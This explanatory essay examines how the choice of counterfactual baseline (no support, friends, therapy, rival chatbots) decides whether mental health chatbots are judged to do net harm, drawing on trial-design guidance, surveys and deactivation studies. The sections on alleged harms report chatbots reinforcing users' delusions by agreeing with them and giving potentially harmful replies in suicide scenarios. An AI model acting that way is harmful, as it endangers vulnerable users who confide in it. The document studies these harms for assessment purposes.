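# Choosing realistic counterfactual baselines when judging chatbot mental health harms

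## What a baseline is and why the verdict on chatbots depends on it

A chatbot is a program that converses with a person in ordinary language. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the 1960s, picked key words out of a message and turned them into open-ended questions. Some people confided in it, although Weizenbaum opposed using chatbots to treat mental disorders. Far more people confide in today's chatbots, which run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. In a poll of American adults by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, 16% said they had used AI in the past year for information or advice about mental health. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, the share was 19.2%, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND Corporation research reported by The Washington Times (2026).

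*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that Americans on balance think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, though sizable shares were unsure. "Help" and "hurt" compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Someone who messages a chatbot at two in the morning might otherwise have lain awake, texted a friend, posted on a forum, called a crisis line or waited for their next therapy appointment. Whether the chatbot hurt that person depends on which of these it replaced and how that would have turned out.

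### Kinds of chatbot

In *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, a presentation to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee, Wright (2025), a senior director of the American Psychological Association, sorted chatbots into three groups by their legal position. The first group is chatbots whose makers claim they can diagnose, treat or cure a disorder. These makers must show the FDA that their products are safe and effective, and as of November 2025 Wright knew of none that the agency had cleared. The second group addresses stress or emotional wellbeing without making medical claims. The third group, which includes ChatGPT and Character.AI, does not claim to address mental health at all, but people use these chatbots as companions and friends.

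For judging harm, it is more useful to sort chatbots by design and use. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and draft text, and users also bring them their troubles. Companion chatbots such as Replika play a continuing character with whom the user has a relationship. Purpose-built therapy chatbots such as Woebot, Wysa and Therabot offer exercises or conversation intended as mental health support. The categories overlap. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a researcher posing as a troubled teenager tested ten "therapy bots", only four of which were purpose-built. The other six were general-purpose chatbots and companions that the researcher had asked to act as therapists, and therapist characters on role-playing services.

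What a chatbot displaces also depends on the kind of chatbot. Someone who installs a therapy app was presumably looking for help and might have looked elsewhere, but someone who starts talking about despair while using ChatGPT to write a cover letter may not have planned to seek help from anyone.

### The harms that people allege

The most serious allegations concern suicide and self-harm. A mother is suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Critics also allege that chatbots feed delusions by agreeing with them, and that users become dependent, withdraw from other people, and put off professional care. In a survey of more than 1,200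 psychologists, described in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, most worried about harm to their patients, including dependence and encouragement of self-harm.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) is the broadest inventory of these harms. A scoping review surveys the research on a topic without grading the quality of each study. This one covers 119 articles: 32 conceptual pieces, 29 empirical studies of chatbots as mental health support, 36 articles on dependence, 15 on relying too heavily on chatbots for thinking, and 7 on "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use.

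The evidence is thinnest for the most serious allegations. Six of the seven articles on psychosis are conceptual. In the seventh, researchers simulated users whose messages grew steadily more delusional, and found that models reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, more readily when the user only hinted at them. None of the seven measured how such replies affect patients. Research on crises has the same gap. Of the 29 studies of mental health support, 18 are vignette or benchmark studies, in which researchers give a model written scenarios and judge its replies, often against clinical standards. Chatbots typically gave adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but overestimated or underestimated the severity of some cases and produced some potentially harmful replies. Harmful replies are a hazard, but Diel and colleagues could not establish from the literature how often users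 act on them or ignore them.

There is more data on dependence and isolation, but most of it is correlational, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Lonely and anxious people score higher on measures of problematic chatbot use, but they may have been lonely and anxious first. One study in the review followed 3,843 adolescents across two time points and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the conditions researchers assigned made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Both results are consistent with unhappy people seeking out chatbots, though they do not rule out that chatbots then make some of those people unhappier.

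The review has no category for delayed care, and the closest available figure is hard to interpret. KFF found that 58% of people who asked AI about mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. Some of them will not have needed to, and others would not have gone even without AI.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out articles on benefits, and they warn against reading their review as a finding that risks outweigh benefits. Their searches ended in November 2025, so the review doesn't cover newer models and studies. In January 2026 John Torous, a co-author of the review, told a panel that researchers had neither a list of the harms nor methods for measuring them, according to the National Academy of Medicine's write-up, *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. The review supplies much of that list, but the harms still need to be measured, and that requires a comparison.

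### Net harm

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the chatbot use that is on trial. A *baseline* is the alternative that an assessment states and against which it compares outcomes with the chatbot. A *comparator* is the condition that the comparison group in a study actually receives. Comparator and baseline can come apart: researchers may test a chatbot against a waiting list when most of its eventual users would have talked to a friend. *Net harm* is then a subtraction:

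**net harm = risk of a bad outcome with the chatbot − risk for the same people under the baseline**

A positive result means the chatbot does harm relative to that baseline, and a negative one means it does good. In the notation of the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), this quantity is Pr[Yᶜ = 1] − Pr[Yᵇ = 1], where Y = 1 if a person gets worse, c is the chatbot and b is the baseline. Epidemiologists call it the causal risk difference.

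Much of what circulates as evidence gives only the risk with the chatbot, not the risk without it. Wright, for instance, cited a 2025 survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues in which 63.4% of people who used language models for psychological support reported better mental health and 9.0% had received harmful responses. Supporters and critics can each quote a figure from it, but neither figure shows the net effect, because bad spells often pass without help and people also get harmful responses from friends and strangers.

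Nobody can observe the formula's baseline risk for the person in question. The textbook illustrates this with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If he would have lived without the new heart, the transplant killed him, but nobody can know whether he would have, because he cannot both have the operation and go without it. The same is true of a chatbot user who gets worse. Researchers can sometimes estimate an average baseline risk by looking at people who resemble the users but did something else instead.

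The comparison then depends on how closely the two groups resemble each other. Random assignment produces groups that are alike on average. Without it, a comparison of users with non-users also reflects whatever led the users to a chatbot, which the adolescent study suggests may be distress. An unexposed comparison group would also be difficult to find now, as the science magazine Nautilus notes.

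When an outcome is rare, as suicide is, it matters whether an assessor reports the change in risk as a ratio or as a difference. Suppose 3 people in a million come to harm with a treatment and 1 in a million without it. The risk has tripled, and it has risen by 2 in a million. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the difference shows how many more people are harmed.

### Tappin's argument

Ben Tappin's central claim in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) is that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the use is compared with, and that changing the comparison can change the sign of the effect as well as its size. Similarly, a drug may look beneficial compared with a placebo but useless, or even harmful, compared with the treatment patients already get. A chatbot that flatters its users may look harmful compared with one instructed to condemn them, which was roughly the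 contrast in one experiment he discusses, but harmless compared with a sympathetic spouse who also takes the user's side.

Tappin does not claim that this point is new. *Causal Inference* makes the same point about aspirin, whose "effect" has no meaning until someone specifies the dose, the duration and the alternative. He complains that headlines about research omit it.

He also concedes that no counterfactual is "intrinsically more 'correct' than another", because different ones serve different goals. A company choosing between two versions of its model learns most by comparing them with each other. He thinks there is a correct counterfactual only when the goal is to understand how chatbots affect individuals and society. In that case, it is whatever people would otherwise have been doing.

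A baseline should rest on evidence about what users would otherwise do, which will differ from one group to the next. Chatbot companies could excuse almost any product by assuming a sufficiently bleak alternative, and critics can just as easily assume a baseline that suits them. The assumption that every user would otherwise have seen a good therapist is hard to square with the global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people given in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. It is no safer to assume that users would otherwise have had nothing. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had turned to AI for emotional support, and most were already receiving clinical care.

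Even with a carefully chosen baseline, two problems remain. First, mass adoption of chatbots can change the alternatives. Tappin suggests that the friend someone would have called may be busy with a chatbot of their own. Statisticians call this interference, and it means that an estimate made when few people used chatbots may not hold when most do. Second, chatbots and their alternatives come in many versions. Companies revise their models every few months, and therapists vary in skill, so an estimate of net harm applies to a particular product in a particular period.

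### An invented case

Suppose 100 people with low mood use a chatbot for three months and 8 of them deteriorate, meaning they worsen on a symptom scale by more than a set threshold. Suppose also that 10 of the 100 would have deteriorated with no support, and 5 in therapy.

Net harm is 8 − 10 = −2 compared with no support, so the chatbot spares 2 people in every 100 from getting worse. It is 8 − 5 = +3 compared with therapy, so 3 more people in every 100 get worse. Both calculations use the same conversations and the same 8 people who got worse. One commentator could write that the chatbot cuts the risk of deterioration by a fifth and another that it raises the risk by 60%, and both would have the arithmetic right, because they disagree only about what the users would have done instead. If the local waiting list for therapy is longer than three months, the figure of 5 does not apply, because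 these users could not have had therapy. In practice, some would have had therapy, some nothing and some something else. This spread is called the counterfactual mix, and net harm depends on its proportions.

The averages also don't show who was harmed. A net figure of −2 could mean that the chatbot spared 2 people and hurt nobody. It could also mean that all 8 people who deteriorated while using it would have been fine without it, and that it spared all 10 who would have deteriorated without it. Even a perfect trial could not distinguish these cases, because it can't observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. So a family may be right that a chatbot contributed to one death even if chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause.

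An assessor first identifies the decision to be made and chooses a baseline that fits it. The assessor then finds out what users would otherwise do and estimates how they would fare under each alternative, including no support, peer forums, crisis lines and therapy. Next, the assessor reviews the research on chatbots and checks what each comparison group received. Only after these steps can the assessor combine the figures into an estimate of net harm. Any policy or ruling that relies on the estimate should state which baseline was used.

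## Matching the baseline to the decision

The baseline for judging whether chatbots do harm is what would happen to users if the decision went the other way. Decision-makers with different options therefore need different baselines. A parliament considering a minimum age for companion chatbots can take a product away from teenagers, but it cannot make them confide in their parents. When a patient asks about a therapy app, a doctor can suggest a support group but cannot shorten the waiting list.

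Designers of clinical trials arrived at much the same rule after years of argument over control groups. In *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, Freedland, King and colleagues (2019) report that a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health in 2017 judged the best comparator to be the one that best serves the trial's main purpose. They add that people who argue about a comparator often disagree about what the trial is for, and that changing the comparator to settle the argument can leave the trial unable to answer its question. Arguments about chatbots go wrong in the same way when one side is thinking of a patient choosing between an app and a therapist, and the other of a regulator choosing whether to allow the app or ban it.

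| Decision | Who usually makes it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a product or set a minimum age | A legislature or regulator | Whatever users would turn to under the rule |
| Change the design | The company, or a regulator that can compel it | The same chatbot with the change |
| License the product as a treatment | A medical regulator | The current standard of care |
| Advise one person | A clinician, a relative or the user | That person's real options |
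| Estimate the effect on society | Researchers | The mix of alternatives that users leave |

### Five decisions

After a ban, users can still turn to other chatbots. If a government bans one companion app, many of its users will presumably move to a rival, so the assessor is largely comparing the banned app with the next most popular one. A rule against all companion apps still leaves general-purpose chatbots, and some teenagers will get round an age check. Bans also affect current and future users differently, because someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year loses something that a child who never starts does not. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), a collection of expert views, noted that no study had yet examined what happens when people stop using these chatbots.

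To judge a design change, the assessor compares the new version of the chatbot with the old one. *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials* (Goldberg, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts the control groups in trials of health apps into 11 types and grades how demanding a test each one provides. Trials that add or remove a single component earn the top grade, but only as tests of that component. So a company that shows its new model flatters users less than the old one has demonstrated an improvement, but both versions might still be worse than talking to a friend. A design change can also drive people away. If a chatbot starts answering every mention of despair with a crisis-line number, some users may switch to a less careful rival, and an assessor who follows only those who stay will miss what happens to those who leave.

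Licensing has the most developed rules. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is the US publication of guidance on control groups from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common standards. A control group lets researchers separate the effects of a treatment from those of time, expectation and other care. Its members may receive a placebo, no treatment, a different dose or another active treatment, or they may be earlier patients whose records researchers use for comparison, or others from outside the trial. A regulator deciding whether clinics may offer a chatbot in place of therapy needs the standard of care as its baseline, because comparison with a placebo would not show what patients lose by giving up therapy. Freedland and colleagues distinguish the standard of care from usual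 care, which is whatever a clinic routinely provides. If guidelines call for weekly therapy but the clinic hands out a leaflet, usual care is a much easier baseline for the chatbot to beat than the standard of care.

To show that a chatbot is about as good as therapy, researchers would normally run a non-inferiority trial. They set a margin in advance and check whether the confidence interval for the difference rules out the chatbot being worse by that margin or more. Suppose therapy reliably prevents 5 in 100 people from deteriorating. With a margin of 6, a chatbot that does nothing could pass, because it is only 5 worse than therapy. With a margin of 4, a chatbot that prevents 2 in 100 from deteriorating would pass in a large enough trial, although patients would lose three-fifths of the benefit of therapy. Researchers therefore usually choose a margin well below the full effect of the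 established treatment.

Trials that compare a chatbot with therapy are harder to trust when they study depression or anxiety. The FDA's E10 guidance lists both among the conditions in which effective drugs often fail to beat placebo, even in well-run trials. So if a trial finds no difference between a chatbot and therapy, it may be because neither helped much. A third group that receives minimal treatment would reveal this, and the psychologist Robert Levenson recommends this design in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection. The comparison unfairly favours the chatbot if most participants have already tried therapy without success, or if researchers measure outcomes before therapy has had time to work.

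An adviser to one person should ask what support that person can reach, afford and bring themselves to use. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One could not pay $200 for therapy and found even a discounted online rate too expensive, so telling that person that therapy works better would not help. Another held back from friends for fear of wearing them out. An adviser might reasonably ask whether the friends would mind, because the baseline should include options that people have wrongly ruled out. For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps around existing support, so the baseline was often the same friends or therapist, but nobody to talk to at night.

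Researchers who want to know how chatbots have affected society need the baseline Tappin proposes, which is whatever people would otherwise have been doing. Much of that will be watching television or sleeping. The baseline for a ban is similar, but a ban would start now, after people have formed habits and attachments, while the effect on society is measured against a world in which chatbots never spread. So even if chatbots have done harm overall, banning them may not undo it.

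### Why trials often use another comparator

Researchers also choose comparators for reasons other than realism. In *Control conditions for randomised trials of behavioural interventions in psychiatry* (2017), Gold and colleagues proposed a framework based on the risk to patients and the stage a treatment has reached. A later article, *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, explains how to apply it. When taking part is risky, researchers should prefer controls such as waiting lists or usual care, because treatments show large effects against them and the trial may then need fewer participants. When the risk is low, they can use active comparators. A waiting list may therefore be a sensible control even if few eventual users would ever be on one. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, Nicholas Jacobson, whose team tested the therapy chatbot Therabot, defends wait-list controls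 as a necessary early step, but thinks that purpose-built tools should ultimately be tested against proven treatments delivered by people.

A demanding comparator isn't necessarily realistic. Freedland and colleagues distinguish stringency, how well a comparator rules out other explanations, from relevance, how closely it matches services that people actually receive. An education programme that researchers invent to give the control group equal attention may be stringent but irrelevant, since no clinic offers it. Goldberg and colleagues put no-treatment controls in their lowest class, but for a user who would otherwise have had no support, no other control is more realistic. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) point out in *The selection and design of control conditions for randomized controlled trials* that a trial's results can depend as much on the control as on the treatment.

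### Writing the question down first

An *estimand* is an exact statement of the effect to be estimated. A second piece of ICH guidance, the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), recommends defining the estimand first and then choosing a design and an analysis to fit it. The same principles apply to safety and to studies without random assignment, so people assessing chatbots can use them too. An assessor who doesn't define the estimand first can try several baselines and report whichever gives the preferred answer.

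For chatbots, a workable template is a single question:

**Among [population], how many more or fewer people have [outcome] within [period] with [exposure] than with [alternative]?**

Each blank specifies part of the formula for net harm, Pr[Yᶜ = 1] − Pr[Yᵇ = 1]. The probabilities describe the population, c is the exposure, b is the alternative, and the outcome and period together define Y. The two examples below are invented.

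| | A teenager's companion chatbot | An adult waiting for therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Parliament is considering a minimum age of 18 | A doctor is considering whether to recommend a therapy chatbot |
| Population | Everyone aged 13 to 17 in the country who uses a companion chatbot at least weekly when the law would start | Adults like the patient: moderate depression, a three-month wait and no immediate risk of suicide |
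| Exposure | Continued access to companion chatbots as companies now offer them | A recommendation to use one named chatbot, in its current version, while keeping a place on the list |
| Alternative | The age limit, and whatever these teenagers then do: evade it, use a general-purpose chatbot, talk to friends, visit a forum or do nothing | The same wait without the recommendation, using whatever support such patients ordinarily find |
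| Outcome | Deterioration on a depression scale, hospital treatment for self-harm, or death | A rise of at least 5 points on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire; psychiatric admission; or death |
| Period | 12 months from the start of the law | 6 months from joining the list |

Changing one entry changes the question. If the teenagers' alternative were a world without any chatbots, the estimate would measure chatbots' effect on society and be of little use to parliament in judging its bill. If the adult's alternative were immediate therapy, the answer might interest the clinic's funders, but the doctor has no such therapy to offer. The teenagers' column also leaves out children who have not yet started using companion chatbots. They need a separate estimand because the law would keep them from forming a habit, whereas current users would have to break one.

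People's circumstances also change during the period. Suppose the adult finds a therapist in week five. Under what the FDA's E9(R1) guidance calls a treatment policy strategy, the assessor counts the patient's outcome anyway, which suits the doctor's decision because some patients will always find a therapist early. Under a hypothetical strategy, the assessor estimates how the patient would have fared without the therapist. The assessor must then specify why the patient goes without one, since therapy might be unavailable or no longer needed. Both examples count death as a bad outcome, because dead patients have no symptom scores and averaging only the survivors' scores could make a dangerous product look good.

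Some people will stop using the chatbot. If the comparison leaves them out, the remaining users may no longer be similar to everyone who went without it, because those who persist could be the people it suited, or the loneliest.

### Is "better than nothing" good enough?

If an assessor finds that, among people with no other support, fewer deteriorate with a chatbot than without one, many would call that a gain. HMP Global's *Is a chatbot therapist better than nothing?* (2026) describes a panel of four Harvard experts who think chatbots may offer meaningful support to people who cannot readily get care, provided someone monitors and improves the chatbots. Alison Darcy of Woebot Health, which developed the therapy chatbot Woebot, worries in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that people hold AI to higher standards than any other health intervention. She has a commercial interest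 in the answer, but the argument need not depend on her view, because withholding a chatbot that helps also harms people, even if nobody can identify them.

Others hold that a company owes its users a duty of care whatever alternatives those users have. Vecchione and colleagues call it a "structurally unfair tradeoff" when people accept risks because they have no other support, while companies design the product to keep them engaged. Their study of 18 people cannot show how common the resulting harms are, but the argument about responsibility requires only some harm that the company could have foreseen and avoided. On this view, a company cannot excuse careless injuries by pointing to the users it has helped, just as a surgeon cannot excuse a careless death by pointing to the lives she has saved.

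Calling a harm "avoidable" still implies a comparison, however, because it means that some feasible change would have prevented the harm. People who appeal to a duty of care are therefore often using the design baseline. Only an outright prohibition requires no baseline. For example, Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who studies people's relationships with technology, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that children should not use AI that presents itself as an alternative to people. Evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness doesn't change her view, because she thinks therapy should build a capacity for relationships, which measures of loneliness don't capture.

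Philosophers have a similar dispute about what harm is. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The formula for net harm applies this idea to groups. Backup causes are a problem for the account. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, but he would otherwise have used a rival chatbot that did the same. He is no worse off than he would have been, so the account implies that the first chatbot did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

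Non-comparative accounts avoid this result by treating harm as putting someone in a bad state, such as pain or psychosis, however they would otherwise have fared. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who defends this view, imagines a rich man who drops gold from an aeroplane onto the people of an island. A piece breaks one man's arm, but he keeps the gold and is better off overall. Shiffrin thinks the donor still harmed him and owes him something. A rescuer who breaks someone's arm to save their life is in a stronger position, because the rescuer prevents a greater harm. By that reasoning, a chatbot that hurts a user while averting something worse is easier for a company to defend than one that hurts a user while entertaining them. Non-comparative accounts suit questions of blame and compensation. They are less useful to a parliament, because some teenagers will end up in a bad state whichever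 way it votes, and it still has to work out which vote would leave fewer of them in that state.

Turkle also objects to "nothing" as a baseline. Her colleagues tell her that mental health care needs AI because "there are no people for these jobs". She replies that the resources now going into AI could train therapists and rebuild community spaces. Her objection is strongest against those who control budgets, such as a health ministry, whose own spending is partly responsible for the shortage of therapists. A ministry that buys a chatbot should compare it with the best other use of the same money, though it cannot simply redirect private investment in AI. The objection has little force against a patient's decision to use a chatbot tonight, because the patient cannot change the shortage and new therapists take years to train.

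### Which disagreements evidence can settle

We can separate disputes about facts from disputes about standards by imagining that everyone accepts the same figures. Of the 100 people with low mood in the earlier example, 8 deteriorate with the chatbot, 10 would have with no support and 5 would have in therapy. Suppose also that a safer design would cut the 8 to 6. A defender of the chatbot points out that 2 fewer people deteriorate than with no support. Someone who believes in a duty of care points to the 2 cases the company could have prevented, and Turkle could point out that therapy would have prevented 3. A government could act on all three points by leaving the chatbot on sale, requiring the safer design and paying for more therapy.

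Baselines conflict when one remedy rules out another. Suppose the company would withdraw the chatbot rather than redesign it, leaving its users with nothing. Insisting on the safer design would then lead to 10 people deteriorating instead of 8. Dropping the demand for that reason treats the total number of people who deteriorate as decisive. Someone might still insist on grounds that don't depend on these figures, perhaps because they believe a company should not profit from injuries it could prevent.

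Many disagreements that sound moral depend on facts that nobody has yet established. A supporter and an opponent of an age limit may agree about what teenagers deserve and differ only over how many would evade the limit or move to a worse product. Turkle's suggestion that spending on AI displaces spending on people is also partly factual. She gives no figures, but budgets and staffing records could help confirm or refute it.

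## Finding out what users would otherwise do

If a country bars teenagers from companion chatbots, some may call a friend, some may lie about their age and some may go to bed. The counterfactual mix assigns a share to each of these responses, and to others such as using a forum, calling a crisis line or seeing a therapist. The shares add up to 100%, so an assessor has to decide how to treat people who would have done several of these things. The assessor could count each person once, under the source they would have relied on most, or count occasions instead of people, so the same user could fall under "friend" on Tuesday evening and "nothing" early on Thursday morning.

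If one app were banned, some of its users would switch to rival chatbots. Researchers who want to measure the effect of all chatbots on society have to work out what those users would do if no chatbot were available.

### Who uses chatbots for support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different questions. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, cites a review that found published figures ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support*, surveyed 24,132 students at English secondary schools and colleges in early 2025 and found that 2.7% had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The questionnaire listed chatbots alongside clinics, friends and websites, which the researchers suspect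 produced a lower figure than surveys that start from AI and ask what people do with it. Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 and found that 35% used AI for mental health concerns at least once a week. But their respondents came from a commercial online panel and probably spend more time online than most people. For American adults as a whole, the 16% that KFF found in a nationally representative sample is a safer starting point.

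Users differ from the general population in ways that affect the mix of alternatives they would turn to. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for mental health support, rising to almost half of those in severe distress. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. An assessor who estimates the mix from surveys of how the general population copes with low mood will therefore overestimate how many users would otherwise see a therapist.

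Even so, many users do have professional help. Of the 638 weekly users in Ueda's survey, 27% were seeing a mental health professional at the time, 53% had seen one in the past and 20% never had. Among the 662 English students who used chatbots for support, 46% had also used health or social care services in the past year and 92% had used some source of support other than AI.

The figures show that very few of these students lacked any other source of support over the year, although 63% said they had wanted additional help. Okechukwu and colleagues take the figures to suggest that chatbots supplement other support rather than substitute for it, but the data are too weak to show this. A student who saw a school counsellor in October and confided only in ChatGPT the following March would count as using both, even if the chatbot was the reason she didn't go back to the counsellor.

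### What is available and what people would use

Limited access to care restricts how many users would otherwise be in therapy. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* reports that 55% of adults with a mental illness in the United States receive no professional services. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel writes in *Chatbot Safety* that about 13.4% of all American adults are in outpatient therapy, a recent rise from 9.5%. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in 2025, and an earlier survey in which 60% of therapists were taking no new patients. In the United Kingdom, an estimated 1.8 million people are on National Health Service (NHS) waiting lists for mental health care (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026, *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*).

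How a wait for therapy affects the mix of alternatives depends on the period the estimand covers. Someone who faces the average American wait can't get therapy tonight, but over six months therapy could make up a substantial share of what they would otherwise have had. Waits also vary widely around the national average. A patient with good insurance in a large city may wait a week.

KFF asked people who had used AI for any health question, physical or mental, why they did so. Being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for 19% overall and 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Lacking a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason for 18% overall and 38% of users under 30. The most common major reason, given by 65%, was wanting a quick answer. Cheaper therapy would not meet that need, and a shorter waiting list would do so only if the wait fell to minutes.

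A source of help that exists and is affordable can still have a share near zero, because people don't use all the help available to them. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed someone who felt judged when talking to other people, even while believing that they weren't really judging. Without the chatbot, that person might not talk to a friend instead, even one with a free evening. It is also possible to underestimate a source's share, because people who say they would never see a therapist sometimes go when things get bad enough or when a relative makes the appointment.

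### Asking users

The cheapest method is to ask users what they would do. In September 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 353 American adults a closely related question, whether they would have anyone to talk to about their mental health if they lost access to AI chatbots. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports that 53% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% said they routinely saw a professional, and 17% said they had nobody. The other 8% said they did not use a chatbot for this purpose.

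The 53% figure measures whether people had friends available to talk to, but the question did not ask whether they would talk to them. It also allowed only one answer, and the options did not include a forum, a crisis line or watching television until the feeling passed. The figure is almost certainly higher than the share of users who would otherwise have confided in a friend.

The interviews by Vecchione and colleagues suggest why even a better question would be hard to answer. Most of their 18 participants had not set out to find emotional support but started using a chatbot for work, study or planning and drifted into personal matters. One could not remember how it had begun. Someone who never decided to seek help cannot easily say which other kind of help they passed over. Interviews are good at finding answers that a questionnaire doesn't list, such as having worries that seem too small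 to bring to a friend, but a sample of 18 people who already used chatbots every week can't show how common each answer is.

Researchers can also ask users what has changed. Ueda and colleagues asked 511 AI users who had at some time seen a mental health professional whether they now went more or less often than before they started using AI. Of these, 28% said less often, 14% more often and 57% about the same. Among heavy users, half said less often. Among people now in therapy, 16% went less often and 26% more often, compared with 35% and 9% of former patients. Much of this difference comes from how the groups are defined, because anyone who had quit therapy altogether would count as a former patient.

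A larger problem is that some of the 28% would have gone to therapy less often even without AI, because they got better, lost their insurance or disliked the therapist. To estimate substitution, researchers would need the same answers from similar patients who did not start using AI. KFF's figures on people who sought human help after using AI have the same weakness. In its poll, 42% of users followed up with a mental health professional, and 7% of all adults had used AI to help them decide whether to seek such care. The chatbot may have prompted some of those appointments, but others were presumably already booked.

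### Following people over time

Diaries reduce reliance on memory. In a time-use diary, people record what they do through the day, so researchers can see which activities people spend less time on as their chatbot use grows. Researchers can also use a phone to prompt people at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. Eight of Vecchione's participants kept a diary for four weeks, noting why they had turned to the chatbot each time, but not what they did the rest of the day. Even a complete diary can mislead if people turn to a chatbot on their worst days, because what they do on better days is a poor guide to what they would have done on the bad ones without it.

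Surveys that return to the same people can track slower changes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at follow-up spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Those who spent less time with others also tended to have lower wellbeing. The researchers interpret this pattern as consistent with displacement, meaning that chatbots take up time people would otherwise have spent with each other.

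If that reading is right, the baseline for companion chatbots should include some human contact, and comparing them with "nothing" makes them look better than they are. But the study can't establish that reading, because Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at follow-up. They don't know whether it fell after people became involved with chatbots or had been low all along. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more for that reason. Also, 63% of participants did not return, though the analysis adjusted for what was known about them. The association is small too, with an estimated path from intensity of use through in-person contact to wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues cite other work that links companion use to loneliness, problematic reliance or less social engagement offline, including a longitudinal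 study by Folk and Dunn (2026), though in such studies the loneliness may have come before the chatbot use.

### Forum and search traffic

If people use chatbots instead of forums, forum posts should fall, and posts are easy to count. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly with control communities, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The results rule out a decline of more than 3.4%. Earlier studies found larger declines elsewhere, including 25% on the programming site Stack Overflow and 8.3% in Reddit advice communities. These results are hard to apply to mental health forums, because people who want sympathy may respond to a chatbot quite differently from people who want facts.

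*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes closer by comparing Reddit users before and after they started using AI companions. Their posting rose by 33% relative to one comparison group and did not change significantly relative to another. This is evidence against the idea that companions simply replace Reddit, at least among people active enough there for researchers to identify them as companion users.

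Traffic figures can hide a shift to chatbots or suggest one that didn't happen. If a forum loses regulars to chatbots but gains newcomers at the same rate, its total traffic stays flat. In mid-2023, many Reddit communities restricted posting to protest the company's new charges for access to its data, and an analyst could mistake the disruption for an effect of ChatGPT. Tappin points out that traces of online activity also omit everything that happens offline, so they provide little evidence of whether someone would otherwise have talked to a friend or lain awake. KFF notes that many search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so someone who would otherwise have searched the web may end up reading AI-written advice anyway.

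### Taking the chatbot away

Experiments in which people stop using chatbots come closest to showing what users would otherwise do. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses and record lapses. People who gave up AI for longer became less lonely and socialised more. Because assignment was random, the usual objection that lonely people choose chatbots does not apply. This is the best evidence so far that people would otherwise spend some of their AI time with other people.

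It is less clear how far this result extends to emotional support. The experiment covered AI assistants used for all sorts of tasks, and the 2,895 participants had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week. People who depend on a nightly conversation with a chatbot might well refuse that offer, and their alternatives matter most for judging harm. Two weeks is also a short time to find a therapist, though it is long enough to call a few friends. Everyone else kept their chatbots, so the experiment cannot reproduce a world without them.

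Companies sometimes run a cruder version of the experiment unintentionally when they withdraw a product. In January 2026 Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, a free AI wellbeing app, from the United Kingdom because it was unclear how regulators would classify it. Stamatis and colleagues then asked former users where they had gone for support.

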